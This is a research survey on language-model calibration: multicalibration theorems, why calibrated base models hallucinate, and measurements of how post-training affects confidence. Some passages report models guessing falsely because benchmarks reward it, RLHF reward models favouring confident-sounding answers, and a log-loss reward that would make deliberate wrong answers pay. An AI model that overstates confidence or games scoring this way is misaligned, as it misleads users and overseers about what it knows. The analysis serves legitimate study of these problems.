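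Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a model will be calibrated over the meanings of its answers when it can easily estimate, from the question alone, how those answers will be distributed. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct. A model can plausibly make this estimate when asked for the capital of France, but it is less likely to manage it for a mathematics problem whose answer emerges only after a page of working. They fully prove their equivalence theorem, but they assume that pretraining exploits every easily learned adjustment. They cite partial theoretical support for this assumption, and their experiments test it indirectly.

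### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated overall but not on particular subjects. Suppose it gives 70% to all its answers and is right on 80% of medical questions and 60% of legal ones, with equal numbers of each. It is right 70% of the time overall, but it is overconfident on legal questions. Multicalibration rules this out for many groups at once. It uses a set of auditors, which are functions that take the input and the prediction and return a weight between −1 and 1. A model is multicalibrated to within γ if, for every auditor, the average of the weight times the error is between −γ and γ.

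In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that minimizing loss can be enough. The auditors are all networks with up to s nodes, and the model is a network with n nodes whose squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for that size. The model is then multicalibrated to within √(α + ε), for all but at most (s + 2)/α values of n. The number α can be any positive number, and a version for log loss also holds. The proof has three steps:

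1. If an auditor finds a violation larger than γ, adding a multiple of the auditor's output to the prediction lowers the squared error by more than γ².
2. The corrected model is itself a network, with only s + 2 more nodes.
3. The lowest possible squared error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with n. It can therefore fall by more than α over s + 2 extra nodes for only a limited number of sizes. At any other size, a violation larger than √(α + ε) would mean that the original network wasn't within ε of the best.

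The theorem covers the misspecified case, where no network matches P. Its condition compares the model with every other network of the same size, so it differs from requiring either a small excess loss or that no simple adjustment lowers the loss.

With auditors of up to 1,000 nodes and γ = 0.1, there are at most about 100,000 unlucky sizes. A useful bound for a small group requires a much smaller γ. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a weight of 1 on that group and 0 elsewhere limits its average error only to γ/0.01. Keeping that error within 5 percentage points therefore requires γ = 0.0005, and there could then be as many as 4 billion unlucky sizes. The theorem also doesn't show whether the usual training algorithms find a nearly optimal network, or how much data they would need.

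### Outcomes that no limited test can tell apart

Calibration compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from predictions, and a more powerful observer could look at more than the predictions. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes and has to tell which kind the outcomes are. It may see only the files and outcomes, or also the predictions for those patients. With more access, it could run the program on other patients or read its code.

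When the tests are given the predictions, passing them is essentially the same as multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues prove that for tests of size s and a permitted difference of ε, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² is enough, however complicated the real process is. If the tests can also run the predictor or read its code, the predictor they construct can be far larger, and they give evidence from complexity theory that some increase is unavoidable.

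A predictor can pass all such tests and still have a large excess loss. Suppose a hidden rule determines every patient's outcome from their file, half of the patients survive, and no efficient test can identify the survivors from the files. A predictor that assigns every patient a 50% chance of survival passes every efficient test. The true entropy is zero, so the excess loss is 0.69 nats per patient, all from information that is in the files but infeasible to extract.

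### Tests on generated text

The same idea applies to language models if the observer compares generated text with real text. A test takes a text and returns 0 or 1, and its advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's text and on real text. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) shows that if a test returns 1 more often on the model's text, then lowering the probability of the texts on which it returns 1 lowers the log loss. For log-linear models, which multiply together factors for a fixed list of features, minimizing log loss therefore removes every difference between the average values of those features in the model's text and in real text.

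This works only if the class of models is rich enough to contain the improved model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modeling people's ages as equally likely from 0 up to some maximum. The model with the lowest loss must extend to 119, the age of the oldest living person, so it gives a probability of about 17% to being 100 or older, which is an obvious error. Lowering the maximum would make the ages more realistic, but it would give the oldest person a probability of zero, making the loss infinite.

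*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the argument from single tokens to longer passages. Each test takes a prefix from a real document and the next k tokens, which come from either the document or the model. The advantage a is averaged over all positions in the documents.

To improve the model with such a test, they divide the text into blocks of k tokens. Within each block, they multiply the probability of every continuation on which the test returns 1 by exp(−a), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With the best placement of the blocks, this lowers the loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token, or 0.000025 nats per token for a = 0.1 and k = 100.

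The models are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Cao and Vempala show that a slightly larger recurrent network can represent the improved model. So if the best network of one size has almost the same loss as the best of the next size up, no test of the given size can have an advantage above a. This argument doesn't require anyone to find or know the test. The loss can fall by a²/(4k) only a limited number of times, so a network size picked at random from a long enough range meets this condition with a probability of at least 90%. The required network size grows roughly as k²(s + k)/a⁴ for tests of size s, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

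Pinsker's bound limits the advantage of a test of any size to √(ke/2) on passages of k tokens, where e is the excess loss per token in nats. To keep this limit at or below 0.1 for passages of 100 tokens, e must be at most 0.0002. Cao and Vempala's condition doesn't require the excess to be below a particular value, but it covers only tests of limited size.

The results differ in what they require and what they cover:

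| Result | Requirement for the model | Tests covered | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound | Small excess loss on the questions | Any comparison of predictions with outcomes | One yes/no answer |
| Smooth calibration | No smooth adjustment lowers the loss much | Comparisons that vary smoothly with the prediction | One yes/no answer |
| Calibration of meanings | No adjustment based on the model's confidence lowers the loss | Confidence in the most likely meaning against accuracy | A whole answer |
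| Multicalibration | Nearly the lowest loss among networks of its size, for most sizes | Networks with up to s nodes | One yes/no answer |
| Log-linear models | Lowest loss in the class | The model's own features | A whole text |
| Cao and Vempala's theorem | Lowest loss among recurrent networks within limits on size and running time, for most limits | Recurrent networks of limited size and running time | k tokens after a real prefix |

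The running time in the last row seriously restricts the theorem. The improved model in the proof considers every possible continuation of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and k = 10, there are 10⁵⁰ of them. The theorem therefore concerns the best among networks that may run for an exponentially long time, and current models are not among them. Some of this running time is probably unavoidable. If documents consist of large numbers followed by their prime factors, a small test can multiply the factors and check the result, but no known efficient method on an ordinary computer can find the factors. *Defensive Generation* (2026) describes an algorithm that does not rely on plain loss minimization and instead constructs its predictions to pass a stated class of tests.

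The theorem covers only the first k tokens a model writes after a real prefix, so it doesn't rule out the drift researchers have measured in long outputs. Averaging over positions can also hide a failure at the start. For documents of 1,000 tokens, the best possible test has an advantage of 0.99 against the 99% junk model at the first token, about 0.02 after one real token, and almost none at the other 998 positions. The average is 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01, the junk model passes every test of this kind, although 99% of the documents it writes from scratch are junk.

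## Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

A model with K = 0 is perfectly calibrated, but it repeats errors as often as they occur in its data. Suppose 30% of the web pages that answer a health question contain a popular misconception. A model that repeated it in only 1% of its answers would be more truthful, but its excess loss would be 0.78 nats per answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this "garbage in, garbage out" and notes that later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

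A model can produce plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, even if every text it trained on was true.

### Guesses from error-free data

Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn.

An idealized example shows why a calibrated base model states falsehoods. Suppose every statement about birthdays in the training data is correct, and 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays never appear there. For these people, a learner can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This prediction is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right one time in 365. But when the model generates an answer, it picks one date at random and states it as fact, so it is wrong on 19.9% of all questions.

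The data distribution P contains no false birthdays, so a small enough K would rule these errors out. But the model can't reach a small K because it lacks the facts it needs. Its excess loss is ln 365, or 5.9 nats, on each question about an unknown person, and 1.18 nats on average. At that K, the event inequality allows up to 69% false answers.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the conflict between prediction and generation with a sentence about what one person had for lunch. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna", since both are likely. If a model writes such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false.

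### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem estimates the rate of such falsehoods from the training data, using a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a fact appears only once in the corpus, the statement containing it is new relative to the rest of the corpus. The share of such statements therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source would contain a new fact.

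Suppose a corpus mentions 2,000 people's birthdays once each and 500 famous people's birthdays 16 times each, for a total of 10,000 mentions. The single-occurrence rate is 2,000/10,000, or 20%, even though 80% of the people appear only once. About 20% of further mentions would then concern people whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

The theorem has four main premises:

- Each document states at most one fact, and none states a falsehood.
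- Possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- The facts are arbitrary, so the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. All of them are equally likely.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Calibration here means that if we group together all the statements that the model generates with probability z, their average probability in the data is also z. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and one that meets this condition, which comes from averaging the data's probabilities within each group. For n training documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

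share of falsehoods ≥ single-occurrence rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

A calibrated model has to give unseen statements, as a group, about as much probability as the data does. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

The lower bound on the rate of falsehoods can't be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that usually repeats a random fact from its training data but, with probability equal to the single-occurrence rate, states a random claim that isn't in the data. It is useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its share of falsehoods is no higher than the single-occurrence rate.

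This version of the theorem gives no useful bound for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting it from 20% makes the lower bound negative. The theorem works better for citations or lunches, where wrong combinations outnumber right ones by far more. The 2025 paper adds prompts and replaces this term with 2/364. With 100 million mentions, a 20% single-occurrence rate and no miscalibration, its theorem gives an error rate of at least 18.0%, and there is a calibrated algorithm with a rate of at most 20.1%.

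Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, to test the relationship. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts. As the single-occurrence rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of falsehoods rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the share of falsehoods being below the single-occurrence rate.

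The theorem also implies that some falsehoods have other causes. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned many times, in catalogs, on web pages and in other works, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a network has to store many other kinds of information. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also attributes falsehoods to limited storage.

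### Why generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai and colleagues derive their birthday result from a more general one about classification. Imagine a test in which half of the texts are valid ones drawn from P, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from a list of E plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test by accepting a text if its probability under Q is above 1/E. If V is the number of valid texts, then

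generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the set of accepted texts. The proof treats the two kinds of classification error separately:

- **Accepted errors.** Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model accepts it, the model also generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
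- **Rejected valid texts.** P contains only valid texts, so these make up half of the probability that P gives to rejected texts. Q gives rejected texts the same total probability as P does, to within δ. At most V/E of this can belong to valid texts, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest belongs to errors.

In the birthday example, the counts apply to each question, so E is 364 and V is 1. The model gives every date for an unknown person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and therefore rejects the correct date. Correct dates for unknown people make up 20% of the valid half, so the classification error is 10%. With δ = 0, the lower bound on the generation error is 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

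The same inequality applies to models that are too simple for their task. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If both are equally common, it must get the choice between "her mind" and "his mind" wrong at least half the time. A better model removes this kind of error, but not errors about birthdays that are missing from the training data.

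### The calibration term as a slope of the loss

The bound is useful only if δ is small. To see why pretraining should make it small, multiply the model's probability for every accepted text by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If P gives the accepted texts a total probability of p and Q gives them q, the loss changes by

ln(1 + (s − 1)q) − p ln s.

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q − p, and δ is the slope's absolute value. If δ isn't zero, a small change to s in one direction lowers the loss. The best s makes the model's total equal p and lowers the loss by kl(p, q), which is at least 2δ² by Pinsker's inequality. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the loss falls by 0.028 nats.

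A small δ therefore requires only local optimality. The condition is weaker than ordinary calibration because it concerns a single threshold. As with the other results based on local optimality, training has to find the adjustment, and it might not for a rare subject. If one document in 10,000 states a birthday, a δ of 0.1 on birthdays alone raises the average loss by about 0.000003 nats per document.

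Developers can check δ directly by comparing the share of real texts above the threshold with the share of the model's samples above it.

### Abstaining, looking facts up and giving up calibration

These theorems don't make falsehoods inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it fits the distribution of real text badly. They therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

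Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A base model learns how often writers say they don't know something, but the facts writers don't know aren't the same as the facts missing from the model's data. The author of an obituary knows the date of birth, and the model imitates that confidence for people it has no information about. The 2025 theorem holds for any proportion of abstentions in the data, and its count of questions that appear only once includes only those with a real answer.

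Looking facts up is another remedy. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built from the training data could prevent invented references. They also see no statistical reason for errors when a model summarizes a document, because the model could check its summary against the source.

A miscalibrated model may also state fewer falsehoods, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, but this depends on where the probability goes. Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which shifted probability toward well-learned facts. This reduced falsehoods by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. By contrast, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example,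 caused miscalibration that increased falsehoods.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, attribute a model's falsehoods to the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They keep the premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If one in a million is true, on average only a millionth of the model's new statements are true, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't change this for a model that continues to make new statements. Their definition of truth is narrow, however. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only statements that Wikipedia might make count as true.

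A model can give up calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense and still express accurate confidence. Hu and colleagues use "semantic miscalibration" to mean a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. For example, a chatbot could decline to state an unknown birthday but answer "1 in 365" when asked how likely 3 July is. It would no longer generate dates as often as they appear in the data, but its stated confidence would be calibrated.

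### New statements that are true

Some facts are systematic rather than arbitrary. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written that down. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts from their theorem.

Scientific hypotheses fall in between, because existing knowledge makes some more plausible than others without settling which are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such hypotheses. If each plausible candidate has between a 10% and a 25% chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates makes one discovery for every three to nine falsehoods.

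Models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences were tested on results from after their knowledge cutoffs. They made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Kalai and Vempala's theorem uses the same statistic to predict falsehoods, so a model that never made a statement absent from its training data would avoid those falsehoods but also miss the discoveries.

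### Tests that reward guessing

Post-trained models can abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still state falsehoods because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave only partial credit.

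"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining earns zero, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being correct is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared two OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini:

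| Model | Instruction about scoring | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Wrong answers cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Wrong answers cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no instruction about guessing, GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter as many wrong answers as o4-mini, but its accuracy was lower. When the question encouraged guessing, the two models performed almost equally. GPT-5-mini therefore gave fewer wrong answers almost entirely because it abstained more often.

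In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check on four leading models of the time. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
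| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's average score at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

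These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite the model's lower accuracy on this test. The company's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Some developers already report other scores. For example, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

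Stating a penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per wrong answer stated in the questions, all four models had negative average scores without the check. They would have scored higher by never answering.

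## Measured calibration before and after post-training

The measured effect of post-training on calibration differs a great deal between models, tasks and kinds of probability. Researchers usually think that pretraining produces well-calibrated models and post-training makes their calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, has the heading "Post-Training Degrades Calibration". The theory supports part of this view, because calibration follows from local optimality for log loss and most post-training optimizes something else. But an objective that doesn't reward calibration doesn't necessarily destroy it.

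### Multiple-choice answers from base models

Calibration is simplest to check on the probability a model gives to the letter of an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt listed each question's options with letters, so every answer was a single token. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It was good even on logic questions that were difficult for the models.

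Calibration depended on the format of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, because the models were biased against choosing it. When they asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### The same probabilities after post-training

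OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. It plots GPT-4's probabilities for answer letters against their accuracy, before and after post-training, on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Before post-training, the two generally matched. According to the report, post-training "hurts calibration significantly". This training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, and it greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Kalai and Vempala consider the loss of calibration consistent with their theorem, since the model also stated fewer falsehoods, but they note that the theorem concerns generated statements, not answer letters.

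The released GPT-4 kept its calibration on some tasks. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were correct. When its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave its answers a similar probability, only 55% were correct.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six newer open models with their base versions on MMLU. It also separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. The errors below are in percentage points.

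| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | Error, base | Error, post-trained without template | Error, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
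| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training raised the average error from 6 to 19 points, and the chat template raised it to 22. The increase varied widely between models. A model that is right 58% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability near 100% has an error of about 42 points, so the smaller Gemma model's probabilities had become almost useless as a measure of confidence. The larger Llama model's error only doubled, and without the template it was lower than the larger Gemma base model's.

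Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of five questions per subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could show a calibration error of a few points by chance. The differences among most of the base models therefore mean little, but the increases of 10 points or more are too large to be chance.

### Measured errors and the theoretical bounds

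The square-root bound on calibration error, √(e/2), where e is the excess loss, is far too loose to explain why the base models were so well calibrated. Each question has one correct answer, so someone who knew them all would have no loss, and the model's entire loss is excess. By Pinsker's inequality, that excess is at least twice the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). The bound is therefore at least the square root of the Brier score. The six base models had Brier scores from 0.11 to 0.20, which put the minimum value of the bound between 34 and 44 points, depending on the model, while their measured calibration errors were only 4 to 10 points.

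Local optimality comes much closer to explaining them. A calibration error of c means that some relabeling of the probabilities would lower the loss by at least 2c² nats per question. This minimum gain is between 0.003 and 0.021 nats for the base models, and 0.36 nats for the smaller Gemma model after post-training. Pretraining could plausibly leave a gain of a hundredth of a nat unrealized on one kind of question. It would be much less likely to leave a third of a nat, but post-training no longer minimizes log loss, so its objective does not target that gain.

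### Why post-training changes calibration

Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 70% chance of being correct and answer B has a 30% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model chooses A with probability a, its expected reward is

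0.7a + 0.3(1 − a),

which is highest at a = 1. Moving from 70% to 100% raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 58% to 70%, but it also raises the calibration error from zero to 30 points. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that, in practice, maximizing reward can put much of the probability on single outputs.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracks this change while training Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only. It tests the model on problems from a 2024 competition, with eight samples for each. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and the standard deviation fell from about 8 points to 3, so it became harder to tell easy problems from hard ones by the model's confidence.

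RLHF adds a second problem, because people may prefer answers that sound certain. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. According to earlier research that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, these reward models often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not the responses are correct. A model can then get higher scores by expressing more confidence, even if its accuracy stays the same.

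Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Like pretraining, it minimizes log loss, but on a different and usually much smaller set of texts. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect the model to remain calibrated on questions like those in the new data.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

Letter probabilities cover only questions with listed options. Nakkiran and colleagues tested open questions by grouping sampled answers according to their meaning:

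1. They gave the model a question along with five solved examples, and sampled 50 answers at the normal temperature.
2. They reduced each answer to a short form, such as a name or number. For mathematics, a program usually extracted the final result. For other questions, a second language model judged which answers agreed.
3. They took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence.
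4. They checked whether that meaning was correct, then compared confidence with accuracy over as many as 10,000 questions per dataset.

The study used two sets of trivia and factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). The models answered with a single word or phrase, with a sentence or, for mathematics only, with chain-of-thought, which is written reasoning before the answer. The study covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

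The theory described earlier implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually predict from the question how their answers will be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or with chain-of-thought, but doesn't rule it out.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Their calibration error had no visible relation to their accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it tends to get wrong. Answering in a sentence rather than a phrase also made little difference to calibration, although a sentence can express the same meaning in many more ways.

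The results for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 illustrate the effects of post-training and reasoning. The errors are again in percentage points.

| Parameters | Base, one sentence | Post-trained, one sentence | Base, with reasoning | Post-trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.7 | 49.0 | 23.0 | 9.9 |
| 8 billion | 3.1 | 50.7 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 2.4 | 50.4 | 20.2 | 15.4 |

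For direct answers, the table fits the common view. Adjusting the model's confidence in its most common answer would lower the log loss by at least 0.5 nats per question when the error is 50 points, and by at least about 0.001 nats when the error is 2.4 points.

With reasoning, the post-trained models had smaller calibration errors than the base models. On GSM8K, the base models were underconfident, while the post-trained ones were mostly overconfident. Underconfidence arises when many chains of reasoning go wrong in different ways. If 30 of 50 chains reach the correct answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%. The most common answer was almost always correct, so base models whose answers varied this way were right far more often than their confidence suggested. This error wouldn't harm someone who only wanted the most common answer.

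The small values in the table are imprecise because the error measure smooths over about 5 points of confidence. A value of 2 guarantees only that the model's confidence is within about 7 points, on average, of perfectly calibrated confidence. This imprecision is too small to affect the comparison with errors of 20 to 50 points.

### Which part of post-training does the damage

Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot combines the effects of several stages of training. Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of these stages by testing three models derived from Mistral-7B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The supervised model was much better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly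 miscalibrated. This result fits what the theory would suggest, though it comes from only one family of models.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) support the same conclusion. In the second paper, supervised fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 points, while DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable. Post-training can therefore improve calibration when it minimizes log loss on suitable examples.

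To test their explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how easily a model could predict its own answers. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, then trained these to immediately output short-form answers in the same proportions as in the model's own 50 samples, whether or not those answers were correct. For chain-of-thought, this meant predicting the final answer without generating the reasoning.

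On GSM8K, the models that could predict their own answers well were also well calibrated. Predictions were poor and calibration errors were large for chain-of-thought and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. Because this test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, a developer could use it to anticipate miscalibration on ungraded questions. The evidence so far comes from 15 combinations of model and style on one dataset.

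Rewording a question can also reveal miscalibration that repeated sampling misses. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Using several paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good for each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording, so 50 samples from a single prompt could agree and make the model seem more certain than it was.

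### Confidence that a model states

Users of a chatbot usually see only the confidence that it puts into words, and a low log loss doesn't make those words accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured stated confidence on MMLU by asking a model how likely each of the four options was to be correct, one option at a time. The model gave its confidence as the probability of the token "true", a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average error over the six models, in percentage points.

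| Way of expressing confidence | Base models | Post-trained models with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 60.8 |
| Verbal phrase | 34.0 | 50.1 |

Post-training made all three worse, but the base models' stated percentages were already off by 39 points, so their poor calibration did not begin with post-training.

A low error on this test can also be misleading. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gives every option 25% has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.1875. The smaller Gemma base model had an error of only 2.1 points for the probability of "true", but its Brier score was 0.1882, so it could hardly tell correct options from incorrect ones. The larger Llama base model had a similar error, 2.7 points, with a Brier score of 0.099, so its probabilities were far more informative.

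The post-trained models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in the model's side of the conversation instead of the user's, confidence stated as a percentage rose by an average of 18 points, and confidence expressed in phrases rose by the equivalent of 27. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. On average, it lowered the calibration error by 10 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 26 for phrases.

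Developers can also train a model to estimate its confidence before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, labeled them as right or wrong, and trained the model with log loss to predict from the question whether it would be right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but the calibration did not reliably carry over to other kinds of questions. On arithmetic, programming and a word-completion test, the predictions were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. For word completion, the model gave low estimates to nearly every question, and adding examples of that task to the training data fixed the problem.

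### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement learning can improve stated confidence if the reward depends on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason, answer, analyze their uncertainty and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

c − (q − c)².

The second part of the reward is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately.

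Log loss doesn't work as a replacement for the Brier score here, even though it makes base models calibrated. With log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero has a reward of 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its answer's chance of being correct is between zero and about 65%. Pretraining avoids this problem because the model can't choose the text it is scored on.

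Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one group of models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer with certainty. They trained another group on 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested each group on its own kind of question and on unfamiliar datasets.

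| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, same kind | Error, same kind | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
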